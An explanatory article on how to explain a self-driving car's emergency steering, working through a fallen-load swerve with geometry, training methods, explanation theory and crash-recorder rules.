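# Explaining why a self-driving car steered as it did in a situation nobody programmed

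## How a learned driving system decides how far to turn

A learned driving system steers a car with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on examples. It can turn the steering wheel in an emergency for which no engineer wrote a rule. Explaining the turn means saying why the wheel moved in that direction and by that much. Investigators, regulators, courts and the people who were in the car's path usually ask for an explanation after a crash or near miss.

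Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when its sensors detect a load that has fallen off a truck and lies in the lane 38 m ahead. The steering wheel turns about 20 degrees to the left and then back the other way. The car clears the load and passes within centimetres of a motorcyclist in the next lane, without a collision. Nobody at the company that built the car wrote an instruction about fallen loads. The 20-degree turn resulted partly from what the car's network had learned and partly from ordinary geometry, and it helps to consider them separately.

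### Who is driving

Asking why the car steered as it did makes sense only if the car was driving itself. The West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform "the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". That task covers all the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic, but not choosing the destination. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and an ADS is Level 3 or above. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) also counts crash avoidance as part of what an ADS does, so the ADS itself made the swerve around the load, not a separate safety device.

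Driver assistance can feel much like automated driving to the person in the seat. But under SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a person using lane centring together with adaptive cruise control is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals and without steering. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, warned that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and then pay less attention to the road. In the fallen-load case, an automated driving system (ADS) is engaged and nobody has touched the wheel.

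### Modules or a single network

Engineers have built these systems in two main ways. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes one of them, the modular design, in which separate components handle perception, localization, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into objects and lanes, localization fixes the car's position, planning picks a path, and control works the steering and brakes. The components pass each other results that a person can read, so after a bad swerve an engineer can check whether perception reported the load and where it placed the motorcyclist. However, an early mistake carries over into every later step.

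In an end-to-end model, engineers train a single network to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command. The standard historical example is PilotNet, a research system that the chip maker NVIDIA began in 2015. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wanted to avoid hand-picked features, such as lane markings and guard rails, and the many "if, then, else" rules they require. Their network had about 250,000 adjustable numbers. They noted that they could not cleanly separate the part that picked out the road from the part that steered. Such a network may have no entry reading "load, 38 m" that anyone could look up.

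Several of the same engineers later argued that this drawback is worth accepting. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) held that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". They stated this as a belief based on experience, not a measured result. The designs also overlap more than the argument suggests. Some newer systems keep distinct modules but train them jointly to improve the final plan. The planner in a modular car may also be a neural network, and its readable inputs then show what information it had but not why it chose one path over another.

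### What training puts in

Most learned driving systems start with imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy human drivers. For PilotNet, NVIDIA recorded video from the front of a car together with the driver's steering at each instant. By March 2016 it had collected about 72 hours of driving. The training software gave the network an image, compared the network's steering with the driver's, and adjusted the weights (the network's internal numbers) to shrink the squared difference. The training data did not label road edges or explain why the driver had turned.

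Competent drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so a network trained only to copy them sees few examples of how to recover once it has drifted, and its small errors grow. The PilotNet team added altered images in which the car appeared shifted or rotated, and paired them with steering that would bring it back within two seconds. Ordinary driving also includes few violent swerves, so the network has similarly few examples to copy when the car is halfway through one. More data helps but doesn't remove the problem. NVIDIA trained and tested a much newer model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), with 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The company's researchers still describe imitation-trained models as brittle in rare and dangerous scenes, where examples are few and the model has only a limited understanding of cause and effect.

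In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, usually in simulation or on recorded scenes, and receives a number, the reward, for how well each attempt went. Training then shifts the system towards actions with a higher expected total of future reward. Engineers write the reward. For Alpamayo-R1, which was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, the part of the reward that concerns the path has three terms: distance from the path a human expert took, whether a collision occurred, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. None of them refers to loads or motorcycles. Their relative weights still matter to the motorcyclist, because a heavier penalty on jerk favours gentler swerves, and a heavier penalty on collisions favours whatever avoids contact. The reward is used only in training. The car's computer does not add up those terms when the car swerves,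 so it would be wrong to say that the car weighed comfort against the risk to the rider.

Even the data and the reward together do not determine exactly which model training will produce. Atakishiyev and his co-authors point out that separate training runs on the same data set can produce different models, because training searches for good weights and can find different ones each time.

### Why a second run may give a different path

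The 2016 version of PilotNet produced one steering value for each image, and would produce the same value again if given the same image and weights. Training on squared error pulls this value towards the average of the steering in similar examples. If half the drivers in the training data steered left around a fallen load and half steered right by the same amount, the average would be straight ahead, so the network could steer the car into the load.

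Many newer models avoid this by sampling: they draw one path from a range of plausible ones. In Alpamayo-R1 a plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second, and so covers a little over six seconds. The part of the model that produces the plan, the decoder, starts from random numbers where the plan should be. It then corrects them in ten steps, each of the form

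new plan = old plan + 0.1 × v(old plan, scene)

Here v is a direction of change that the network learned to predict. The engineers mixed real human plans with random noise in varying proportions and trained the network to output the difference between the plan and the noise. "Scene" stands for the camera images, the car's recent motion and, in this model, a short text of reasons that the model generates first. After ten steps, the noise has become a drivable plan.

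The model can produce a different plan if it starts from different random numbers. A second run on the motorway scene might shift the car 1.3 m instead of 1.5 m, brake harder, or go round the other side. When NVIDIA's researchers test the model, they draw six paths for the same scene and measure how close the best one comes to what the human driver did. If the software stores the starting noise and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the model will produce the same path again. Otherwise, part of the reason the car took that path is chance, although training determined which paths were possible and how likely each one was.

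### From a path to an angle

Early PilotNet output 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, although it is often described as outputting a steering angle. The engineers used the inverse because a car going straight has an infinite turning radius, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right. They used radius instead of wheel angle because the same wheel angle produces different turns in different cars. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), most end-to-end models until then produced a steering angle and a speed or pedal command for the next instant. Other controllers then converted those targets into steering torque and brake pressure.

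NVIDIA later changed PilotNet to output a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next stretch of road. Bojarski, Chen and their colleagues explained that the path a car takes at a given steering angle depends on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. They added that a single angle doesn't show where the car is heading next and is awkward to combine with a separate obstacle detector. In the newer version, each training example was a line of 100 points, one metre apart, and an independent controller steered the car along the line the network produced. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists trajectories, control commands and manoeuvre decisions among the outputs of current models, and some models also state reasons.

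With a trajectory model, explaining 20 degrees of steering means explaining why the system chose its path and why that path needed 20 degrees. The choice of path is learned, while the steering calculation is often textbook engineering that anyone with the car's dimensions can check. Either part can be at fault. If the network planned a shift of 1.3 m and a badly tuned controller overshot to 1.5 m, the near-miss has a conventional cause that studying the network would not reveal.

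### The fallen load in numbers

Braking alone would not have stopped the car before it reached the load. This calculation assumes that 0.3 s pass between the first usable sensor reading and the car's response. (NVIDIA measured 99 ms for Alpamayo-R1's computation in a vehicle, and the actuators also take time to respond.) In 0.3 s the car covers 7.5 m, which leaves 30.5 m. Hard braking at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s takes 25² / (2 × 8) = 39.1 m, so the car would reach the load at √(25² − 2 × 8 × 30.5) = 11.7 m/s, about 42 km/h.

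The car has just enough room to swerve. If a shift of 1.5 m is enough to clear the load, and the car has to end up parallel to the lane again, the quickest way to do this within a limit of 5 m/s² is to accelerate sideways at that rate for half the time and in the opposite direction for the other half. The shift is then the acceleration times the square of the total time, divided by four, so the manoeuvre takes √(4 × 1.5 / 5) = 1.1 s. The car travels 27.4 m in that time, or 35 m with the delay, which leaves 3 m.

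A car moving at speed v with sideways acceleration a is following a curve of radius v²/a, here 625 / 5 = 125 m. In a gentle curve the angle of the front wheels is roughly the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) divided by that radius. So

road-wheel angle = wheelbase × lateral acceleration / speed²

With a wheelbase of 2.9 m, this comes to 2.9 × 5 / 625 = 0.0232 radians, or 1.3 degrees. A steering ratio of 15:1 means the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the road wheels, which gives 20 degrees. At the midpoint of the manoeuvre, the car points about 6 degrees away from the direction of the lane. All three angles describe the same swerve, so an account that gives one without identifying it is easy to misread.

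Small changes to the assumptions move the answer a good deal:

| Change to the example | What it alters | Peak angle at the steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20° |
| Shift of 1.0 m in the same time | The path | 13° |
| Shift of 2.0 m in the same time | The path | 27° |
| Smooth steering that uses the whole 30.5 m | The path | 25° |
| Steering ratio of 12:1 | The conversion | 16° |
| Wheelbase of 3.2 m | The conversion | 22° |

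The basic calculation's largest simplification is that it lets the wheel jump instantly from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right, which no steering motor can do. In the "smooth steering" row, the sideways acceleration instead rises and falls as a sine wave, which raises the peak needed to fit the swerve into the distance from 5 m/s² to about 6.3 m/s². The calculation also holds the speed constant, although a real system would probably brake as well, and braking tyres have less grip left for turning. It ignores tyre slip, which in most cars means that the wheel must turn somewhat further than the formula gives, and it assumes a flat, dry road. Twenty degrees is therefore a fair estimate of the size of the turn, but the actual angle may have been different.

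The contentious choice is how far to shift the car. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a centred car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side. A shift of 1.5 m puts its side 0.7 m over the line, where the motorcyclist was. A smaller shift would have left the rider more room but reduced the clearance from the load by the same amount. The steering formula works equally well for a shift of 1.3 m, so the geometry cannot explain why the system selected 1.5 m.

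### Three senses of "never programmed"

People who say that nobody programmed the swerve may mean that no rule covered it, that no training example resembled it, or that no test included it. Each claim requires different evidence.

Almost by definition, an end-to-end model has no rule for a swerve, or even for a gentle bend on a quiet road. The 2016 PilotNet, for example, had no rule for bends. The absence of a rule therefore does not make an event unusual. Engineers still shape the outcome through their choice of data, reward and controller. The PilotNet team trained the network only on stretches in which the driver stayed in lane and discarded the rest, deliberately leaving out swerves across a lane line.

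Training examples resemble an event to varying degrees, and people are poor at judging the resemblance by intuition. In a 2017 paper on how PilotNet steers, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues reported that a partly hidden construction vehicle was among the image regions that most influenced PilotNet's steering. As far as they knew, no such vehicle had appeared in the training data, yet they reported no trouble from it. In the same period, NVIDIA prepared a PilotNet car for a demonstration in Las Vegas using data recorded on the course during a rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and when the organisers changed the fencing and banners, it failed to stay in its lane until the team retrained it. Searching the training data for boxes on motorways is therefore not enough in the case of the fallen load, because the light, the traffic alongside and the car's own speed may matter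 as much.

A missing test is the easiest of these gaps to document, because developers usually know which scenarios they ran. But a test can include a scenario without checking the behaviour in question. The simulator that NVIDIA used for PilotNet in 2016 counted any departure of more than one metre from the lane centre as a failure and returned the virtual car to the centre, so a successful 1.5 m swerve would have scored as an error. The closed-loop tests of Alpamayo-R1, in which the model controls a simulated car, are far more demanding, with 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, but the other road users follow the paths they took in the original recording. A simulated motorcyclist would stay on his recorded path whatever the car did, while a real one might brake or veer away.

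A situation is fully novel when no written rule covers it and it is unlike both the training examples and the test scenarios. No written rule covers the fallen load, but only the developer is likely to have the records needed to check whether it resembles anything in training or testing.

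## What counts as an explanation of a steering decision

People who ask why the car turned may want to know several things, including whether the fallen load resembled anything in the training data. Engineers have no standard list of what else they may want to know. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), no detailed definition of an explainable autonomous system transfers easily between systems, so designers have to establish who will receive the explanations and what the system will be doing.

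A 2017 paper on the accountability of AI by Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. As summarised in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, a 2021 survey of the research by Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

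That list suits a case where a bank refuses a loan, since the bank and the applicant both know what was decided. After a near-miss, people may disagree about what the car did, and they will also want to know whether it should have done it.

### Five questions about one swerve

For a swerve it helps to separate five questions. The answers below are invented, but an investigation could produce answers of each kind.

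| Question | Possible answer for the fallen load | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The steering wheel turned 20 degrees left and then back. The car moved 1.5 m sideways and missed both the load and the motorcyclist. | Whether the system had detected either of them |
| What did the system compute? | The network produced a path with a 1.5 m shift, and the controller converted it into 20 degrees. | What in the sensor data led to that path |
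| Which feature of the scene made the difference? | When engineers remove the load from the recorded scene, the network plans a straight path. | Why the network responds to such a load with a shift of 1.5 m |
| Why did training give the network that tendency? | The reward penalised collisions far more than jerk, and drivers in the training data kept well clear of obstacles. | Whether 1.5 m was reasonable with a rider alongside |
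| Was the turn justified? | Possibly not, if a smaller shift would have missed the load and left the rider more room. | Whether the system responded to the load at all, or missed it by luck |

The questions need different evidence. Measurements of the car's motion can establish what happened, and logs of the plan and the controller's commands show part of what the system computed. Engineers look for the feature that made the difference by changing the recorded scene and running the model again. The influence of training is the hardest to test, because a firm answer would require training more models with different data or a different reward and comparing how they swerve. Judging whether the turn was justified also requires a standard of good driving.

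An account of what a car did and why that was justified can miss a fault in its planning system. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested a real car on a closed course and a private lot with a safety driver on board. The car reliably and correctly stopped for a cyclist, but a display of what the planner was responding to showed the probability of "Close to cyclist" below 1 per cent throughout. The researchers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit him. Separate built-in rules had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

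More detail does not always help. Zablocki and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness and intelligibility, in which a full account of a system's processing would be complete and faithful but might be incomprehensible. A printout of every multiplication in the 2016 PilotNet would show what the system computed, but it would not help the motorcyclist understand why the car steered as it did.

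### Why 20 degrees and not 10?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses the example of a system that identifies a bird as a crow. Pointing to the beak, feathers, wings and feet doesn't properly explain why it chose crow instead of magpie, because a magpie has them too. A good answer gives a difference, such as colour. Similarly, "there was a load in the lane" explains why the car swerved instead of going straight, but not why the wheel turned 20 degrees instead of 10, because the load would have been there in either case.

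Steering angles raise a further difficulty because they lie on a continuous scale. When a system sorts birds, an explanation can identify what put an image on one side of the boundary between "crow" and "magpie", but angles have no such boundary. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) therefore treat the reference value, here 10 degrees, as a crucial part of the question, and they want the answer in the same unit as the output. Many existing methods measure everything from zero, sometimes implicitly, and large but uninteresting effects can then dominate the result. For steering, zero usually means straight ahead, so such a method would explain why the car swerved at all, rather than why its steering angle differed from 10 degrees.

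The arithmetic is simplest for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The contribution of one input is then

contribution = weight × (value in the actual scene − value in the reference scene)

and the contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. If the reference scene produces 10 degrees and the actual scene 20, they total 10 degrees. Neural networks are not linear, and researchers have several competing methods for dividing up the difference.

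The choice of reference scene matters as well, because many scenes would produce 10 degrees. In the simplified swerve calculated earlier, the steering angle is proportional to the sideways shift divided by the square of the distance the car takes to complete it. A shift of 1.5 m over 27.4 m needs 20 degrees. Halving the shift to 0.75 m would reduce the angle to 10 degrees, and so would spreading the full 1.5 m over 38.7 m. "Because the car moved 1.5 m instead of 0.75 m" and "because it used 27.4 m instead of 38.7 m" are therefore both correct explanations, but each compares the swerve with a different reference scene.

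If the reference scene has both the smaller shift and the longer distance, the angle there is 5 degrees, and the two factors together account for the other 15. Shapley values, a method from game theory that Letzgus and colleagues discuss, divide this difference by averaging over the order in which the factors change. Whichever factor changes first adds 5 degrees, and the other then adds 10, so each is assigned the average, 7.5 degrees. This explains only how the path became an angle. Explaining the network's choice of path would require applying the same method to features of the scene, such as the position of the load and the distance to the motorcyclist.

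The geometry also shows whether 10 degrees was a realistic alternative. The car had 30.5 m left once it began to respond, too little to complete the gentler swerve. It would have moved about 1.36 m sideways by the time it reached the load, 14 cm less than it did. If the car cleared the load by less than 14 cm, a 10-degree turn would have hit it. With more room, 10 degrees might have been enough, and a full answer would also have to explain why the network left the spare room beside the load and not beside the rider.

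For systems that make plans, *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes a contrastive answer that presents an alternative plan and shows that the chosen one is better on some measure. The planner that Kenny and colleagues studied suits this approach because it generates several candidate paths, scores each on how closely it resembles human driving, and selects the highest-scoring one. An engineer could look up the score of a gentler swerve, but a low score would mean only that the path looked less like human driving, not that it was less safe. A network that outputs a single path provides no scored alternatives for this comparison.

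A good answer for the fallen load might go as follows. The network planned a shift of 1.5 m. When engineers moved the load half a metre to the right in the recorded scene and changed nothing else, the planned shift fell to 1.0 m and the angle to 13 degrees. Removing the motorcyclist changed the angle by less than one degree. Fifty runs from different random starting points gave angles between 17 and 23 degrees, so the network was unlikely to have produced a 10-degree turn by chance. This answer is in degrees, and other engineers with the same model and data could check it. It also raises a safety concern, because it suggests that the motorcyclist's presence had almost no effect on the steering.

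### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) draws this distinction between explanations that reflect the relevant computation and those that are "merely plausible to a human reader". Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may select or optimise post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the decision, for how well they persuade users.

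Kenny and colleagues found a case in which a plausible explanation was not faithful to how the car made its decision. Their test car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the display showed that the probability of "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and the same peak on the display. The driver's explanation was therefore wrong, and the faithful one was harder to believe because it involved a vehicle that wasn't there.

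The display could be trusted this far because the researchers replaced the last layer of the planner's network with one that assigned probabilities to readable concepts, such as "Close to cyclist", and made the final path scores depend only on those probabilities. The concepts on the display therefore determined which path the car took. But the display was faithful only to that last step. It could not explain why the planner treated an empty stretch of road as a stopped vehicle, as the researchers acknowledge. The concept labels were also often wrong about the scene. When the network assigned one, it matched the correct label only 23 per cent of the time, so the display could correctly show which concepts determined the path even when those concepts misdescribed the scene. The case also concerns braking, and a swerve would need to be tested separately.

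In a follow-up online study, 120 people saw reconstructions of events from the road tests. Those who also saw the display's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first ideas than those who saw a generic explanation, with average agreement ratings of 3.4 and 5.5 respectively. A convincing but false explanation might also have changed people's minds, so removing the cone is better evidence that the explanation was true.

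### Does an explanation need a rule?

A sceptic might object that all this effort is misplaced, because a decision made without a rule has no explanation to find. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain an action is to cite the rule that the driver, human or machine, was following.
2. The car followed no rule when it swerved around the load.
3. Therefore nobody can explain the swerve.

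The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the second is close enough to true. The network's weights are arguably a rule, since they determine its output for any input, but nobody wrote that rule or can read it off the weights.

The first premise is much weaker, because people often explain things without rules. Rust can explain why a bridge collapsed. Miller notes that much research on explaining AI involves finding the main causes of a decision, and his own account also compares the decision with the alternative the questioner has in mind. Neither approach requires a rule, and the three questions from Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues don't mention one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that people affected by automated decisions should receive counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. "If the load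 had been half a metre further right, the car would have shifted 1.0 m" is one such explanation, and engineers can test it without understanding the inside of the network.

The sceptic can answer that a bridge does not act, and that explaining an action means giving the reason for it. But in ordinary speech, "the reason" can mean either what caused the action or what would justify it. A cause doesn't have to be a rule. A justification needs a standard, but the driver need not have been following it. Someone who has never read the highway code can still drive in accordance with it, and others can judge whether he did.

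The sceptic is right that a written rule such as "keep half a metre from any obstacle" would let the motorcyclist know what to expect from the next car, provided the car obeyed it. A counterfactual about one scene is much narrower. The same network might respond differently to a load of another shape or in different light, so engineers would have to test many variations before they could make any general claim.

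A human driver who swerves around a load in little more than a second has no time to consult a rule, yet police officers and insurers still ask why, and often accept the answer. That answer may be partly a reconstruction. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their own choices and instead report a cause that seems likely. In one of their studies, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as the reason. Shopping is very different from emergency driving, but a driver who says "I saw the motorcyclist and left him room" may also be sincerely reporting what he infers he did rather than what he remembers.

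A lawyer could reply that she can at least cross-examine the driver. She can ask when he first saw the motorcyclist, compare his answer with the tyre marks, and press him on any contradiction. He may admit that he was looking at the radio. She can't question a network that outputs only a path. A network that also generates text may produce a fluent answer to every question, even if none of the answers had anything to do with the steering.

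Cross-examination is good at exposing lies and contradictions, but much less good at correcting a driver's honest but mistaken account of why he steered as he did. Engineers can run a model through the same scene many times and change one thing at a time, which no court can do with a driver. They need the sensor data and the exact version of the software, and an outsider also needs the company's cooperation. Lawyers can still cross-examine the people who chose the training data and wrote the reward. For the narrow question of which feature changed the steering, a well-preserved model is better evidence than a human driver's testimony. If the company kept nothing, the testimony is better, because others can at least check it.

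### What different people need

Passengers usually need a short explanation. In the user studies that Zablocki and colleagues review, explanations increased trust more when given before the car acted than after, and too much information could make passengers anxious. But a swerve that lasts 1.1 seconds leaves no time for an explanation beforehand. Afterwards, the car should probably tell the passenger that there was a load in the lane, that it steered around the load, and whether it is safe to continue.

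Engineers want to know what to change. An explanation of one swerve is of limited use to them unless it reveals a pattern, so they group test results by situation to find conditions in which the system repeatedly fails. If the motorcyclist had no effect on the planned path, they need to know whether other motorcyclists also have no effect, and whether more training examples would fix the problem.

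Crash investigators need causes, and some popular methods can't identify them. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, derives 19 criteria for explanations from three safety standards and a published guidance document. For investigating incidents, an explanation should locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was of a known kind, and help engineers update the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The paper then compares the criteria with the output of six kinds of method. SHAP, which uses Shapley values to rank inputs by their contribution to an output, was the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explainable driving. However well engineers apply SHAP, a ranked list doesn't show what caused what. In one test, the researchers caused a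 failure by changing the brightness of the images, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth.

They conclude that investigators need causal methods, which neither of the two surveys they consulted had found in use. This conclusion depends partly on a strict reading of the word "causal" in the standards, and they accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their own trial also shows that a causal explanation can be incomplete. They used 1,996 clips of real driving to fit a causal model to the effects of seven kinds of image disturbance, including fog and darkness. The model connected only three of the seven to changes in the car's path, whereas a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven.

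Courts and regulators may need the most detailed explanations. Zablocki and colleagues expect them to require exhaustive and precise explanations, for experts who can spend a long time on them. A lawsuit might call for source code, training data or a thorough analysis of the system's performance, as well as an account of the particular decision. A court must also decide whether the manoeuvre met the legal standard, because no analysis of the network can settle that question.

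The same survey lists "persuasive explanations" among those suited to end users and citizens, and reserves complete explanations for judges, regulators and insurers. A persuasive explanation may do little harm to a passenger who wants reassurance. But the motorcyclist is a citizen who may also have a claim against the company, and if he receives an explanation chosen to persuade him, he may never learn that he has grounds to ask for a better one.

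### The Molly problem

In the fallen-load case, the motorcyclist can at least describe what he saw. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, convened a focus group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving, which used a harder case to find out what the public expects. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no eyewitnesses, and the group asked what should happen next. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the group, told Swissinfo that the thought experiment was meant to get people to think about what information matters and how explainable an AI system needs to be.

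Balcombe's organisation, the Autonomous Drivers Alliance, set up an online survey with Matthias Uhl and Sebastian Krügel of the Technical University of Munich. They presented the findings at a 2020 summit, when the survey had 300 responses, according to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*. A later presentation by Balcombe (2022) gives the fullest results but no sample size. Its headline percentages match those from the summit, so they probably come from the same responses.

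| What the software should be able to recall | Expect it | Unsure | Do not expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the collision | 99% | – | 1% |
| Speed at the collision | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Whether it detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Whether it took action to reduce the risk | 98% | 1% | 1% |
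| What action it took | 96% | 3% | 1% |

Among respondents, 97 per cent expected the car to be aware of the collision, and 94 per cent expected it to stop at the site. The car should be able to recall near-misses similarly, according to 88 per cent, while 7 per cent disagreed. Asked whether the law should prohibit software that lacks such recall, 73 per cent said yes, 12 per cent said no and 15 per cent were unsure.

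These figures show strong support among respondents, but they are weak evidence about the wider public. The organisers circulated the survey before a discussion of self-driving cars, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. The question also mentioned no price, which makes recall sound free. In a separate survey on behaviour after a collision, described in ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), people said they were willing to pay for the necessary equipment, but less strongly than they said they wanted it.

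Nearly everything in the table concerns what happened or what the system detected and did. The survey results include nothing about which feature of the scene changed the decision, or why training had produced that response. In the fallen-load case, a record of the car's speed, the moment it detected the motorcyclist and the 20-degree turn would not explain why it moved 1.5 m. The people who wanted this kind of record might well have wanted more.

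ITU's report sets a higher standard for the developer, who would have to show how the car assessed the risks before it hit Molly and why it failed to avoid her. It says engineers should be able to reassemble the system's recorded data into a form people can interpret. This is easiest for a modular system. With an end-to-end model, engineers might have to test the model to find out how Molly affected the decision.

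Without witnesses, nobody outside the company could easily tell whether its account was faithful or merely plausible. A near-miss may leave even less evidence. At the 2020 summit, Balcombe said that existing event data recorders focused on collisions and that there was no common way of detecting a near-miss. The car that passed within centimetres of the motorcyclist never touched him, so such a recorder might not have recorded the swerve.

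## What the vehicle records before and after an event

Most new cars contain an event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of motion and control data around a crash. A self-driving car may also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records what the driving system detected, requested and did. Many makers also keep their own logs, which can be far larger than either. After the near-miss with the motorcyclist, an investigator might find evidence of the swerve in anywhere from none to all three of these sources.

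A car cannot keep everything its sensors produce. Eight cameras that each take ten two-megapixel images a second, at three bytes per pixel, generate 480 MB a second before compression, or 1.7 terabytes an hour. Recorders therefore write to temporary memory, where new data soon overwrite the old. When something triggers the recorder, it copies the last few seconds into permanent memory and often keeps recording for a few seconds more.

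| | Crash recorder (EDR) | Recorder for automated driving (DSSAD) | Maker's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags, often steering | Changes in the system's status; around a trigger, also detected objects, requested steering and images | Whatever the maker chooses, possibly including planned paths |
| Trigger | A sudden change in velocity, or an airbag firing | A change of status, or an event such as a collision | The maker's choice |
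| Period covered | 5 s before the crash, or 20 s under a newer US rule | For images, 7 s before to 7 s after the trigger under new UN rules | The maker's choice |
| Who can read it | Anyone with a suitable tool and legal access | Anyone with legal access, through a standard interface | Usually only the maker |

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, singles out two DSSAD fields, the status of the automated system and whether a human or the software was in control. These fields show who steered around the load, but not why the software turned the wheel 20 degrees. The magazine describes the EDR as a source of "what-happened info", and is too generous in describing the DSSAD as a source of "why it happened info".

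### The crash recorder

Under both the US and the UN rules, an EDR's main trigger is a change in velocity of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Steering and braking can't produce such a change, because it requires an average acceleration of 14.8 m/s² and ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide about 10 m/s² at most. The car in the example accelerated sideways at 5 m/s², so its velocity changed by at most 2.7 km/h in any 150 milliseconds. Its EDR would have stored nothing unless an airbag or a similar device fired.

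Even a collision that seriously injured the rider might not have triggered the car's crash recorder. Suppose the car weighs 1,800 kg, the motorcycle and rider together weigh 300 kg, and the car hit them at 2.7 m/s, its greatest sideways speed during the swerve. If all three then moved sideways together, the car's velocity would have changed by 2.7 × 300 / 2,100 = 0.39 m/s, or 1.4 km/h.

When a crash does trigger the recorder, the saved readings may be too far apart to show how far the wheel turned. US rules used to require five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. *Event Data Recorders*, a final rule from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that took effect in January 2025, extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with a compliance date of 1 September 2027 for most makers. In the smooth-steering version of the fallen-load example, the wheel peaks at 25 degrees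 and the whole swerve takes 1.22 s. At two readings a second, one reading could fall 0.25 s before the left-hand peak and the next 0.25 s after it. Both would put the wheel at 25 × cos(2π × 0.25 / 1.22) = 7 degrees, so an investigator might conclude that the car had barely turned left. At ten readings a second, the highest reading would be at least 24 degrees.

According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the UN rules for EDRs in cars and light vans exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. An investigator therefore needs other evidence to show when and where a crash happened. The rules also don't require a maker to record an item if the car has no sensor or system that provides it.

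The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, wanted more than a longer recording. In *Response NHTSA NPRM Event Data Recorders*, it told the regulator that the proposed rule would not be enough to fully understand crashes involving driver assistance. That criticism concerned cars with a human driver, but it applies even more to an ADS, because there is no driver to explain what they were trying to do.

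At their February 2026 meeting, UN experts postponed deciding what an EDR in a self-driving car should store, because they first wanted to analyse the overlap with the DSSAD, according to *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. They also left open how long a recorder should store data around automatic emergency braking. The group plans the next two stages of its EDR work for March 2027 and November 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

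### The recorder for automated driving

The first UN rules for a DSSAD applied to a narrow kind of automation, a system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the DSSAD to log events such as activation, deactivation, requests for the driver to take over, detected collisions, and the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second or so. For the fallen load, the log could contain entries for the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, even though there was no collision. Those entries would be useful proof that the system had responded to a danger. But they would not include a steering angle, and they might both have the same time because the swerve lasted only 1.1 seconds.

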